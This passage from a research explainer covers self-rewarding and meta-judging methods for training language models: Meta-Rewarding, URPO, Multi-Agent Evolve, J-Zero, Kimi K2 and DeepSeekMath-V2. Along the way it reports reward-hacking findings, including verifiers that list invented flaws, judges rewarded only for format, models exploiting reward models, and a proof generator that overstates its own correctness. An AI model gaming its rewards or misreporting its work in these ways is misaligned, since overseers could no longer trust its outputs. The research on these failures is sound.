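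*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* also reports more favorable results. The final model beat the original Llama model in 17 of 18 instruction categories on AlpacaEval 2, although mathematics and travel improved only slightly. Longer answers do not explain its lead, since its answers averaged 2,003 characters against the baseline's 2,005. On MT-Bench, it scored 8.29 overall and the baseline scored 8.03, a small difference on a benchmark that separates models poorly.

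Wu and colleagues also tried replacing the self-judge with Starling-RM-34B, an external reward model with about four times as many parameters. After one round, the resulting model scored 24.63% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.85% for meta-rewarding. They suggested that Starling's bias toward long answers might explain the lower score. A larger external judge therefore does not necessarily produce better training pairs, although this comparison covered only one reward model and one round.

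### Was this improvement without human supervision?

According to the abstract, the results suggest "the potential for self-improving models without human supervision". That is a fair description of the rounds themselves, in which no person wrote an answer, ranked answers or checked a grading, but a less accurate one of the whole experiment.

Yuan and colleagues used human rankings to select the evaluation examples from which the model learned its grading format. Those examples may also have improved the model's answers, since its Arena-Hard score rose by 3.6 points after this training alone.

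People also wrote the rubric that both the judge and the meta-judge used. Llama 2-Chat generated the training prompts using human-written examples. The choice of 11 gradings relied on a comparison with human judgments, and Meta had already instruction-trained the starting model.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge the evaluation data in the body of their paper and say they used no other human data beyond what had gone into the starting model. A more exact claim would be that the model improved without new human labels during the rounds. Testing the stronger claim would require a run without the evaluation data, which they do not report.

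This dependence is common. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training methods, notes that self-trained judges remove human preference labels from different parts of the process, but that many still use initial supervised training, human-written prompts or a human-designed judging format.

### Can a model recognize its better gradings?

The method depends on the meta-judge picking the more accurate of two gradings. Wu and colleagues tested this indirectly. They compared the trained judge with GPT-4 and human rankings, with mixed results, and measured the quality of the answers. Li, Mohamud and colleagues (2025) tested it directly in *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges*.

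The researchers used JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs in which objective checks establish which answer is better. A judge model gave a verdict on each of 350 pairs. A meta-judge then rated each verdict and its explanation from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept only those rated above 4.5. They measured precision, the share of kept verdicts that were correct. If a model can recognize its own good judgments, precision should be higher than the share of correct verdicts before filtering.

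| Judge | Meta-judge | Correct before filtering | Correct after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Itself | 50.29% | 51.76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPT-4o | 50.29% | 67.77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Itself | 61.71% | 68.89% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Itself and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by vote | 61.71% | 77.26% |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged about as well as random guessing, and checking its own verdicts made a difference of only 1.5 points, which is well within the noise for 350 verdicts. This raises some doubt about Meta-Rewarding, which used a model of the same size from the previous Llama release. GPT-4o could pick out Llama's better verdicts, so they differed in quality in ways that Llama itself could not detect.

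The comparison with Meta-Rewarding is imperfect. JudgeBench tests knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and its pairs are deliberately difficult. A small model may be better at comparing gradings of everyday advice. Li and colleagues also had the meta-judge rate one judgment at a time. Meta-Rewarding has it compare two gradings of the same answer, and that task might be easier.

Checking itself raised GPT-4o-mini's precision from 62.34% to 73.68% on knowledge questions but lowered it from 78.57% to 71.43% on mathematics. Adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second meta-judge raised overall precision further. The voting rule required approval from more than half of the meta-judges, which meant both of them, so some of that gain may have come from stricter filtering rather than from Claude's different perspective. A strict filter can reach high precision by discarding many correct verdicts,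 a loss that precision doesn't measure.

A second experiment tested meta-judging as a source of training data. Trivedi, Gulati and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only as a judge in *Self-rationalization improves LLM as a fine-grained judge* (2024). After supervised training on labeled gradings, the model wrote 10 judgments of each example, and the researchers turned these into DPO pairs in several ways. One method chose a judgment whose score matched the known correct score and rejected one that was off by at least 2 points. Another treated the most common score as correct. A third had the model rate its own judgments.

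On RewardBench, which measures how often a judge prefers the better of two answers, the supervised judge scored 0.69. Training on pairs based on known scores raised this to 0.75, and training on pairs based on the most common score raised it to 0.72. Pairs based on the model's ratings of its own judgments brought it no higher than 0.71. Looking into this poor result, Trivedi and colleagues found that the supervised model could not meta-judge reliably and tended to favor judgments that gave higher scores.

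In these results, training a judge with DPO on pairs of its own judgments worked well when known scores determined the pairs, but less well when the same small model acted as meta-judge and decided which judgment was better. A simple majority vote did at least as well as the meta-judge.

### Combining several judges

A meta-judge can also reconcile the verdicts of several judges without any training. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (*Judging with Many Minds*, 2025) compared this with a debate, in which one model gives a verdict and another criticizes it. They changed details that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of the answers or a statement that most people preferred one of them, and measured how often the verdict stayed the same.

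Debate made the judges less stable. When GPT-4o-mini debated with itself about answers from MT-Bench, the share of its verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers changed fell from 79.3% to 66.7% after one exchange. Meta-judges did better than debate. A meta-judge that selected one of the existing verdicts was about as biased as a single judge, but one that read all the verdicts and wrote its own was less biased.

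Meta-Rewarding's meta-judge can only choose among gradings that the judge has already written. Given the findings of Ma and colleagues, it may be worth trying a version in which the meta-judge writes a new, better grading to use as the chosen one. However, their experiments used several models as judges, whereas Meta-Rewarding's 11 gradings all come from one model and are likely to share more errors.

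Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) reviewed this research in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* and concluded that stacking layers of language-model judges has limited value. The models share similar biases, and meta-judging mostly checks whether a judgment is consistent. A judgment can follow the rubric perfectly and still praise a false answer. Consistency is still useful, because a judge that applies its rubric erratically gives the actor noisy labels. Meta-judging is best suited to reducing that noise, but has no obvious way to correct an error that the judge and the meta-judge share.

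### Giving the meta-judge something to check against

Other methods train a judge using labels that don't depend on its own judgments. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes one called Self-Taught Evaluators, which starts with instructions that people wrote and generates a good answer and a deliberately worse one for each, so the intended verdict is set in advance. The judge compares the two answers, and training keeps only the reasoning that leads to that verdict. This works without a meta-judge, but the judge learns only from the kinds of flaws the method can produce.

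In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) kept the meta-judge and trained it on expert ratings. Their judge, which they call a verifier, reads a mathematical proof, lists its problems and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. They first rewarded the verifier for matching experts' scores. But the verifier could still get this reward if it correctly scored a flawed proof as 0 and listed problems that the proof didn't have.

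To close it, experts also rated the verifier's written analyses, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier to predict those ratings. The verifier's reward became a product:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

The verifier's reward is the product of three factors: a check of the response's format, 1 minus the distance between the verifier's score and the expert's, and the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis. A correct score therefore receives no reward if the analysis includes an invented flaw and the meta-verifier rates the analysis 0.

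The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier that measured this quality had also supplied part of the training reward, so some of the increase could reflect the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly. But unlike the meta-judge in Meta-Rewarding, this meta-verifier had been trained on expert ratings of analyses.

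Shao and colleagues argue that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, which is the best general argument for meta-judging. They used meta-judging to label new proofs automatically. The verifier analyzes each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks the analyses that report problems. A majority vote decides whether each of those analyses is valid. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no reported problem is confirmed, the proof gets a 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

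Training began with human labels, but this process replaced them entirely in the last two iterations. The researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no figure. The process could also set aside uncertain cases. Meta-Rewarding can't, because it takes the best and worst gradings for a prompt even when the comparisons between them are unreliable.

A meta-judge can also be given the correct evaluation. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing and checking proofs, gives its meta-verifier an account of the real errors in each proof and tells it not to grade the proof again. The meta-verifier only checks whether the verifier found the first fatal error and whether it reported errors that don't exist. This is much easier than deciding which of two gradings is better without knowing what is wrong with the answer, but someone must identify the errors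 beforehand.

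## How is self-judging used inside reinforcement learning?

In the loops described so far, the model grades tens of thousands of answers before training on the resulting pairs. Reinforcement learning alternates between grading and training in much smaller steps. In each step, the model answers a batch of prompts, a judge scores the answers, and the scores serve as rewards for updating the model. A run can include hundreds of steps, so if the model is its own judge, the judge may change hundreds of times.

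### From pairs to rewards

DPO uses only which of two answers scored higher, whereas GRPO uses every answer and how far apart their scores are. The four answers to the tomato question had average scores of 4.67 (A), 4.00 (B), 2.67 (C) and 4.33 (D). Their mean is 3.92 and their standard deviation is 0.76, so GRPO gives A an advantage of 0.99, B 0.11, C −1.65 and D 0.55. D, which DPO did not use, therefore becomes more probable too, while B barely changes.

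This uses more of the judge's information, but also more of its noise. Suppose three answers averaged 4.00 and the fourth averaged 4.33 because of one stray grade. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation would give the fourth answer an advantage of 1.73, well above A's. General leniency doesn't change the advantages, because adding a point to every score also raises the group's average by a point.

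As in the original loop, rewarding answers doesn't directly train the judge. To train it directly, developers need a separate reward for its judgments, and they have to decide what to base that reward on.

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewards the judge for agreeing with existing preference labels. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewards it for correctly formatted output. *J-Zero* retrains a separate judge on pairs of answers and decides which answer is better based on how each was produced. Kimi K2, a large model from Moonshot AI, learns to judge partly from tasks with checkable answers.

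| System | Starting model | Judge | What the judge learns from | Outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URPO | Qwen2.5-7B | The same model | Agreement with known rankings | Preference labels, problems with answers, open-ended prompts |
| Multi-Agent Evolve | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | The same model | Correct output format | None, or 967 questions without answers |
| J-Zero | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, base versions | A separate reward model | Pairs ordered by how the answers were produced | None during the rounds, but the judge comes already trained |
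| Kimi K2 | Kimi K2 after supervised training | K2 itself | Preference data, then tasks with checkable results | Preference data, human-written rubrics, problems with answers |

### URPO: agreement with known rankings

Lu and colleagues at Moore Threads AI argue that a judge needs outside preference data, because a model that relies on its own judgments could learn to exploit their weaknesses. Their method mixes three kinds of task in one GRPO run. The model solves math and coding problems that a rule can check, judges existing answers whose ranking is known, and answers open-ended prompts and scores its own answers.

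In the judging task, the model sees a question with $N$ answers and writes a score for each. The reward is Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree:

$$\tau = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{sign}\big[(s_i - s_j)(g_i - g_j)\big]$$

Here $s_i$ is the model's score for answer $i$, and $g_i$ is that answer's place in the known ranking, with higher numbers for better answers. Each pair of answers counts +1 if the model orders it correctly, −1 if it reverses the order, and 0 if it gives both the same score. The result is the average over all pairs.

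Suppose the known ranking of the tomato answers, from best to worst, is A, D, B, C, and the model scores A at 8, B at 7, D at 6 and C at 3. Four answers form six pairs, and the model puts only B and D in the wrong order, so the reward is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. If the model had given B and D the same score, the reward would have been 5/6, or about 0.83. The model writes eight evaluations of each set of answers, and GRPO reinforces those with an above-average reward.

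For an open-ended prompt, the model writes eight answers, scores them together in one judging prompt, and uses the scores as rewards. This takes much less compute than the original loop, which would have needed 24 gradings for eight answers.

However, Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the scores, while GRPO also uses their spacing. With the known ranking above, scores of 8, 7, 6 and 3 for A, D, B and C would give a perfect tau, and so would scores of 10, 3, 2 and 1, so nothing in the judge's training favors either set. Used as rewards, the first set would give D an advantage of 0.53 and the second would give it −0.28. The model would learn to write more answers like D from the first set and fewer from the second.

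Lu and colleagues left out the open-ended prompts for the first 100 steps, so that the model had some practice at judging before its scores began to count. They compared URPO with GRPO runs in which a separately trained reward model scored the open-ended answers. One of these reward models output a single number, and the other wrote out its scores as URPO does:

| Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval 2 | Average on six mathematics tests |
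|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.61 | 24.73 |
| GRPO, single-number reward model | 36.40 | 32.08 |
| GRPO, generative reward model | 42.24 | 32.66 |
| URPO | 44.84 | 35.66 |

GPT-4o judged the AlpacaEval answers, so the scores aren't comparable with those in earlier sections. URPO's lead of 2.6 points over the better baseline could be noise on its own, but it is more convincing because URPO also led in the other three comparisons. It led by 2.5 points on Qwen3-8B, by 5.3 on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra reasoning training, and by 3.0 when training started from a supervised checkpoint of Qwen2.5-7B. The advantage in mathematics was less consistent, at 3.0 points in the main experiment and between −0.2 and 1.0 in the other three.

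The best evidence that the self-assigned rewards help comes from a run without the open-ended prompts. Training only on reasoning problems and preference data lowered the AlpacaEval score from 41.61 to 31.43. When training also included the self-scored open-ended prompts, the score rose to 44.84, so the model's own scores more than offset the damage from the other training.

Lu and colleagues also measured the judge on RewardBench, where the starting model scored 57.22, the generative reward model 83.55, and the run without open-ended prompts 85.15. They cite 85.15 in the abstract to show that URPO produces a better judge than the reward model it replaces, but the judge from that run had never scored the model's own open-ended answers. A run on preference data and self-scored prompts, without reasoning problems, reached 84.70, so self-scoring at least appears compatible with good judging.

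When Lu and colleagues left out the preference data and kept the other two kinds of task, the score was only 62.39. Solving problems and scoring its own answers taught the model little about judging. They conclude that a base model needs human preference data before it can usefully reward itself. Their results support this for judging accuracy, but they don't report how well the model trained without preference data answered open-ended prompts.

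### Multi-Agent Evolve: a reward for format

Multi-Agent Evolve trains a model without preference labels or answer keys. Chen and colleagues have one model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, play three roles. A proposer writes questions, a solver answers them, and a judge scores both. All three share weights, which the system updates at every step.

Under the judge's rubric, an answer with any factual, logical or arithmetic error should get 1 to 3 points out of 10, a correct answer with small omissions 4 to 7, and a flawless one 8 to 10. Half of the solver's reward comes from this score and half from putting its answer in the required tags. The proposer's reward is split equally among the judge's rating of the question, the format, and the question's difficulty, which is 1 minus the solver's average score on a scale from 0 to 1.

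The judge's own reward depends only on the format of its output, not on its accuracy. It gets 1 if the output contains exactly one readable score, 0.5 if it contains several, and 0 otherwise. A judge that gave every answer 7 out of 10 in the required format would therefore earn the maximum reward.

Errors by the judge can also affect which questions the model trains on. If the judge keeps marking correct answers to some kind of question as wrong, those questions look difficult, and the proposer gets more reward for writing them. The judge is supposed to filter out bad questions, but it may not recognize the ones it can't mark correctly.

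Even so, the model improved. Chen and colleagues averaged its scores on 22 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge:

| Training of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Overall average |
|---|---|
| None | 55.33 |
| Supervised training on 967 questions with answers | 53.87 |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner, which checks its tasks by running code | 57.72 |
| Multi-Agent Evolve, starting from 16 questions the model wrote | 58.51 |
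| Multi-Agent Evolve, with the 967 questions but no answers | 59.87 |

The lead over Absolute Zero Reasoner is small. The supervised baseline is also weak, because it was trained on only 967 questions from 14 datasets, and the training made the model worse.

To see what each role contributed, the researchers switched off its training. Without judge training, the average fell from 59.87 to 57.24, which suggests that the judge learned something useful. Removing the format reward, which is the judge's only reward, lowered the average only to 59.44. If the researchers removed it for all three roles, the judge had nothing to learn from, yet the model kept nearly all its gain, which makes the judge's contribution harder to believe. If they removed it only for the proposer and solver, the two results are compatible.

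The run without solver training reached 57.79, about 2.5 points above the starting model, even though it received no reward for its answers. Practice at writing questions and evaluations may have improved its answers, since the roles share weights. But some of the gain may have come from better formatting. On every benchmark except the coding ones, only text inside the answer tags was scored, so a model could score higher just by using the tags properly. The largest gains fit this explanation. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the score rose from 78.20 to 92.28 in the run that started from 16 questions.

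Multi-Agent Evolve therefore shows that a model can improve, at least for a while, without a reward for its judge's accuracy. The judge probably relied on abilities that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct already had.

### J-Zero: order without labels

J-Zero trains its judge on right and wrong preferences without asking anyone, including the judge, which answer is better. A challenger writes tasks and a solver answers them. Both start as copies of the same base model and then train separately. The judge is Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an existing reward model from a different model family, which outputs a number rather than a written evaluation.

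J-Zero is not self-rewarding in the strict sense, because no model grades its own answers and the judge shares no weights with the solver. Its "zero data" claim applies only to its iterations, which use no outside data. Skywork's developers had already trained the judge on a large collection of preferences curated by people and AI systems.

Each round has three phases. The challenger trains for 5 steps to write tasks on which the solver scores badly. The solver then trains for 15 steps to score well on the tasks where the judge's scores vary most. Finally, the judge trains for 8 steps on two kinds of preference pair:

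- The solver's answer to a task is the chosen one, and the challenger's answer to the same task is the rejected one. The solver has practised answering, while the challenger has practised only writing tasks.
- The challenger splits a task into three to five subtasks, the solver answers each, and the challenger combines the results. The combined answer is the chosen one, and the solver's ordinary answer is the rejected one.

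The judge stays fixed while the solver trains and changes only between phases. Because its own scores don't determine the labels, it can in principle learn to correct its biases.

These labels depend on assumptions, which the researchers tested by having Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, pick the better answer in each pair. In the first round, its choices matched 87.9% of the labels that favored the solver over the challenger, but only 21.1% of those that favored the combined answer. The judge trained on equal numbers of each, so about 54.5% of its first labels matched Claude's choices, barely better than chance. The combined answers became more reliable as the solver improved, winning more than half of the comparisons from the fourth round and roughly 70 to 80% later. By then, agreement with the solver-over-challenger labels had dropped to about 66%.

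J-Zero's main baselines are R-Zero, which rewards the solver for matching its own most common answer, and G-Zero, which uses no judge. The first average in the table below covers mathematics, general reasoning and instructions that a program can check. The second covers AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and a creative writing test, all judged by language models.

| Qwen3-4B | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
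|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| G-Zero | 47.41 | 10.89 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 |

J-Zero raised Qwen3-8B's two averages from 50.67 to 58.55 and from 13.23 to 23.41. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained much less, at 1.9 and 0.4 points. For every method, the researchers reported the last checkpoint before either average began to fall, so they also used the benchmarks to help decide when to stop.

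With a frozen judge, J-Zero achieved about 82% of its full gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones, and still beat both baselines, R-Zero and G-Zero. Much of its lead therefore comes from having a strong reward model, which neither baseline had. Updating the judge still helped, especially on open-ended tasks. The two versions stayed close for three rounds, then the frozen-judge version levelled off while the full system kept improving through the tenth. This timing is consistent with the weak labels in the early rounds.

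Updating the judge also helped in a second experiment with a smaller, 3-billion-parameter judge, but by less. It added 0.6 points on checkable tasks and 2.8 on open-ended ones, compared with 1.7 and 4.4 for the larger judge. Oddly, the small frozen judge produced a better open-ended score than the large frozen one, 19.58 against 16.37. The run with the large frozen judge may have gone badly, which would make updating look more valuable than it is.

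### Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4

At least two developers have used self-judging to train large models for release. In 2025, Moonshot AI used it for Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. The Kimi team wanted to extend reinforcement learning beyond tasks with checkable results to tasks such as writing a research report.

Moonshot AI first used supervised training on a mixture of public and in-house preference data to teach K2 to judge answers. During reinforcement learning, K2 writes several answers to an open-ended prompt, then ranks them by comparing them in pairs. It applies three sets of rubrics. The core rubrics cover clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone. The second set is meant to prevent reward hacking and rules out answers that open with praise for the user or explain why they are good. Human annotators wrote the third set for particular kinds of instruction.

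Tasks with checkable answers ground K2's judging, because their results continually update it during training. Moonshot AI expects that learning to tell right solutions from wrong ones will also improve K2's judgment of essays and advice. That seems plausible for skills such as noticing a contradiction, but less likely for taste, since knowing that an integral is correct doesn't much help in deciding which of two condolence letters is kinder. For matters of taste, the preference data and the rubrics probably matter more.

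K2 also shows how a rubric can shape the actor in an unwanted way. The rubric penalizes disclaimers and rewards direct, decisive answers. Moonshot AI acknowledges that this can favor confident answers even to ambiguous questions, and that K2 may overstate its certainty as a result. Checking more mathematics problems wouldn't fix this, because the judge is applying the rubric correctly.

In Moonshot AI's own evaluation on open-ended Chinese prompts, K2 won 65.4% of comparisons with OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o-latest and lost about 17%. These results reflect the whole training process, so they can't isolate the effect of self-judging.

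DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, appears to have taken a similar approach with DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (jianyuh, 2026), a technical summary of the model, reports that the actor serves as its own generative reward model on tasks that are hard to verify, and that training improves its answering and judging together. This second-hand account is weaker evidence than DeepSeek's own description would be.

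DeepSeek used self-judging in the first stage of V4's post-training. It says it first trained separate experts for different domains, using supervised training and GRPO, then combined their skills in one model through on-policy distillation. In this kind of distillation, the final model generates text and learns from the experts' guidance on it. Any effect of self-judging on the released model would therefore have come largely through those experts.

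## Does self-rewarding work for mathematics and reasoning?

Mathematics was a weak point of the original loop. On MT-Bench, the model's average score for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17 out of 10 over the two rounds, compared with 3.93 for the SFT baseline. Its average for the other five categories rose from 8.55 to 9.10. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell in both rounds.

Yuan and colleagues suspected that their seed prompts limited the gains in mathematics and reasoning, because the prompts came from Open Assistant, which contains relatively few reasoning tasks. More mathematics prompts would probably have helped, but the way the model graded its answers was also a problem.

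### Why a five-point grade works badly

An example problem is to find the original price of a shirt that costs $40 after a 20% discount. The correct answer is $50, because $40 is 80% of the original price. A common mistake is to add 20% of $40, which gives $48.

A clear explanation that reaches the wrong answer of $48 is still relevant, addresses the whole question and reads like an AI assistant's work, so it could score four or five points under the original rubric unless the judge detected the mistake. A correct solution consisting only of "40 ÷ 0.8 = 50" might score three. DPO would then train the model to prefer the wrong solution.

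Judges miss such mistakes. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 missed them in most of the trials by Zheng and colleagues. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) also cites a finding by Huang and colleagues that language models have difficulty judging whether their own solutions to complex problems are correct.

Suppose a model solves every problem 60% of the time, and its grades are unrelated to correctness. In 24% of its preference pairs, the chosen answer would be right and the rejected one wrong. In another 24%, the reverse would be true, and in the remaining 52%, both answers would be right or both wrong. The helpful and harmful pairs would cancel out, and the model could learn only style from the rest.

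*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of using GPT-4o to judge long mathematical solutions. When GPT-4o scored whole solutions with the original rubric, its agreement with people was 0.32. When it compared two candidates for a single step, agreement was 0.88. Part of this gap comes from the easier format, since guessing between two steps would match people about half the time. But the comparisons were also more consistent, at 0.84 against 0.72 for the scores.

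### Comparing one step at a time

Zhang and colleagues built a training loop around such comparisons. In Process-based Self-Rewarding, the model writes a solution in numbered steps and judges several candidates for each step before moving on.

The model first needs seed data for both skills. To teach it to write in steps, the researchers had OpenAI's o1 divide 28,889 existing solutions into steps without changing their content. No dataset of step comparisons existed, so they made one in three stages:

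1. They trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on PRM800K, a collection of solutions in which people had labelled the individual steps. This produced a process reward model, which estimates how likely a step is to be good, given the problem and the steps before it.
2. They generated candidate steps by Monte Carlo tree search, which branches into several possible next steps and explores the promising branches further. At each level, they paired the step that the process reward model rated highest with the one it rated lowest.
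3. They had o1 compare the steps in each pair, in both orders, and explain its verdict. They kept a pair only if o1 made the same choice both times and agreed with the process reward model.

This left about 4,200 comparisons for training and 500 for testing. Supervised training raised judging accuracy on the test comparisons from 57.2% to 92.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 73.4% to 95.6% for a 72-billion-parameter model. The test measures agreement with o1 and the process reward model, which could themselves be wrong, but it shows that the model had become a capable judge before the first round.

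During a round, the model writes six candidates for the next step and compares them. Each candidate's score is the number of others it beats. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring steps form a preference pair, as the chosen and rejected steps respectively. The model adds the chosen step to its solution and repeats the process. If all six candidates have the same score, it discards the previous step and its preference pair, then tries again from there.

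For the shirt problem, a solution might begin by calling the original price $P$. Candidates for the next step could include $0.8P = 40$, which is correct, and $P = 40 + 0.2 \times 40$, which is not. A good judge would label the first step as chosen and the second as rejected.

Training uses the DPO loss from earlier, except that the prompt now contains the problem and all the steps so far. For step $t$, with chosen step $s^+$ and rejected step $s^-$, the margin is

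$$m = \beta\big[\Delta(s^+ \mid x, s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1}) - \Delta(s^- \mid x, s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1})\big]$$

When DPO compares whole solutions, it can make correct steps less probable just because they appear in a solution that later goes wrong. Step-level pairs avoid this because both candidates continue the same partial solution.

Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds, which the paper labels M2 to M4, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-72B. The rounds used only 400, 800 and 1,200 problems. For comparison, they also ran the original method, in which the model scores whole solutions. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests, ranging from GSM8K to competition problems:

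| Stage | 7B, whole solutions | 7B, steps | 72B, whole solutions | 72B, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36.1% | 36.1% | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| After seed training | 51.9% | 51.3% | 57.1% | 55.9% |
| After round 1 | 50.2% | 53.8% | 58.7% | 59.4% |
| After round 2 | 51.1% | 54.2% | 58.5% | 59.3% |
| After round 3 | 53.1% | 55.7% | 55.8% | 60.6% |

Over three rounds, step-level training raised the smaller model's average by 4.4 points and the larger model's by 4.7. Scoring whole solutions raised the smaller model's average by 1.2 points and lowered the larger model's by 1.3. This whole-solution baseline also trained on mathematics problems, so poor prompts can't fully explain the original loop's weak result.

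The averages probably overstate the gains, because they give two very small tests the same weight as the others. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and AMC 2023 has 40. The larger model went from 4 to 7 correct on AIME and from 18 to 23 on AMC, and those eight problems account for about four-fifths of its average gain. On the other four tests, step-level training still did better than whole-solution scoring, adding an average of 1.3 points for the larger model and 2.6 for the smaller one, compared with 0.2 and 0.9. Supervised seed training contributed much more than the self-rewarding rounds.

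On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the larger model's solutions also came to have fewer, longer steps. The average number of steps fell from 8.4 to 5.5, while the average step length grew by more than half. Zhang and colleagues link this partly to the judge's preferences. If the model learns to pack more reasoning into each step, the comparisons become coarser, and over more rounds this could weaken the method's main advantage.

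The seed comparisons relied on human step labels, but those labels may be replaceable. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes how to train a process reward model without step labels or known final answers, using a language model's next-token probabilities as evidence of whether a step is correct. The paper also reports that reinforcement learning was more robust with this reward model than with a supervised one, which the language model quickly learned to exploit.

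### Letting the answers vote

Prasad and colleagues' method, Self-Consistency Preference Optimization (ScPO), uses no judge. It has the model solve a problem several times and counts how often each final answer appears. A solution with the most common answer becomes the chosen response, and one with the least common answer becomes the rejected response. The idea is that correct solutions all reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones.

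For mathematics, the model writes eight solutions to each problem. In the first round, the researchers dropped any problem where no answer received at least four votes. They also weighted each pair by the difference in votes:

$$w = \frac{V(y_w) - V(y_l)}{8}$$

Here $V(y)$ is the number of solutions with the same final answer as $y$. Suppose the model solves the shirt problem eight times. Some of its solutions reach $48 by the common mistake, and others reach $32 by subtracting another 20%:

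| Final answers | Chosen | Rejected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 five times, $48 twice, $32 once | $50 | $32 | 0.50 |
| $50 three times, $48 three times, $32 twice | None | None | No pair |
| $48 six times, $50 twice | $48 | $50 | 0.50 |
| $48 seven times, $50 once | $48 | $50 | 0.75 |

The vote works in the first case, and the threshold removes an uncertain problem in the second. In the last two cases, the majority is wrong, so the model learns to avoid the correct answer. The weight strengthens this training when more solutions share the mistake.

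This can happen often if the model has a strong misconception. If it makes the same mistake in half of its attempts, at least four of eight independent solutions will share that mistake about 64% of the time. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) makes the same objection to majority-vote rewards and instead takes the reward from a model in a different family. Without a check like this, further rounds of training could lead the model to give the same wrong answer in every attempt.

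The loss combines DPO with a second term that directly raises the probability of the chosen solution:

$$\mathcal{L} = w\left[-\log\sigma(m) - \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x)\right]$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen solution. With DPO alone, the loss can fall even as both solutions become less probable, as in the earlier example. The second term discourages this.

Prasad and colleagues ran two rounds of training, labelled M1 and M2, on the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3. The model also trained on new problems written by the instruction-trained version. Nobody had to solve these problems because the labels came from the vote.

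| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.17% | 14.46% |
| External reward model picks the pairs, two rounds | 50.11% | 18.08% |
| Supervised training on majority answers, two rounds | 56.71% | 16.96% |
| ScPO, round 1 | 61.03% | 17.36% |
| ScPO, round 2 | 63.91% | 19.72% |
| Known answers pick the pairs, two rounds | 64.29% | 20.32% |

On both tests, ScPO came within a point of training on known answers. Its gain on GSM8K is larger than any the model-as-judge methods achieved during their rounds. But ScPO started from Llama 3's base version, which had no instruction training, so some of the gain may have come from the model learning to set out a solution and state its final answer properly.

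The second round mostly taught the model to give in a single attempt the answer it would have chosen by voting. Single-answer accuracy moved closer to the accuracy of a test-time vote among eight answers, but the vote's accuracy fell slightly between the first and second rounds, from 71.49% to 71.11% on GSM8K and from 25.70% to 24.58% on MATH.

The method gets less usable training data from harder problems. Only about a quarter of the original MATH problems produced a clear majority answer. Requiring the chosen answer to have just one vote gave 6,700 training pairs, but the chosen answers were correct only 18 percentage points more often than the rejected ones. Requiring about 70% of the votes raised that difference to 68 points but left only 700 pairs, and the model trained on them scored 14.76%, barely above the base model. Requiring half the votes worked best.

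Prasad and colleagues held out about 800 problems with known answers from each dataset and used them to choose both this threshold and which checkpoint to keep. The procedure therefore used some known answers, although none entered the training pairs.

ScPO also worked on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles for which the researchers had no solutions to train or tune on. Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from solving 11.6% of the puzzles to 18.1%, passing the 70-billion-parameter version's 17.2%. The 8B model trained on the test puzzles themselves, so the result doesn't show how well it would do on new ones. Most of the improvement was on easy puzzles, while accuracy on hard ones rose only from 0.4% to 2.5%.

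### DeepSeekMath-V2: learning to grade a proof

Voting on a final answer doesn't help when the task is to prove a theorem, because a proof with a fatal gap reaches the same conclusion as a correct one. For proofs, Shao and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath-V2 with the proof verifier and meta-verifier described earlier. They also trained the proof generator to grade its own work.

The generator needed this training. When they asked it to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore had it write a proof $Y$ followed by a self-analysis $Z$ with a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward was

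$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z\big), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

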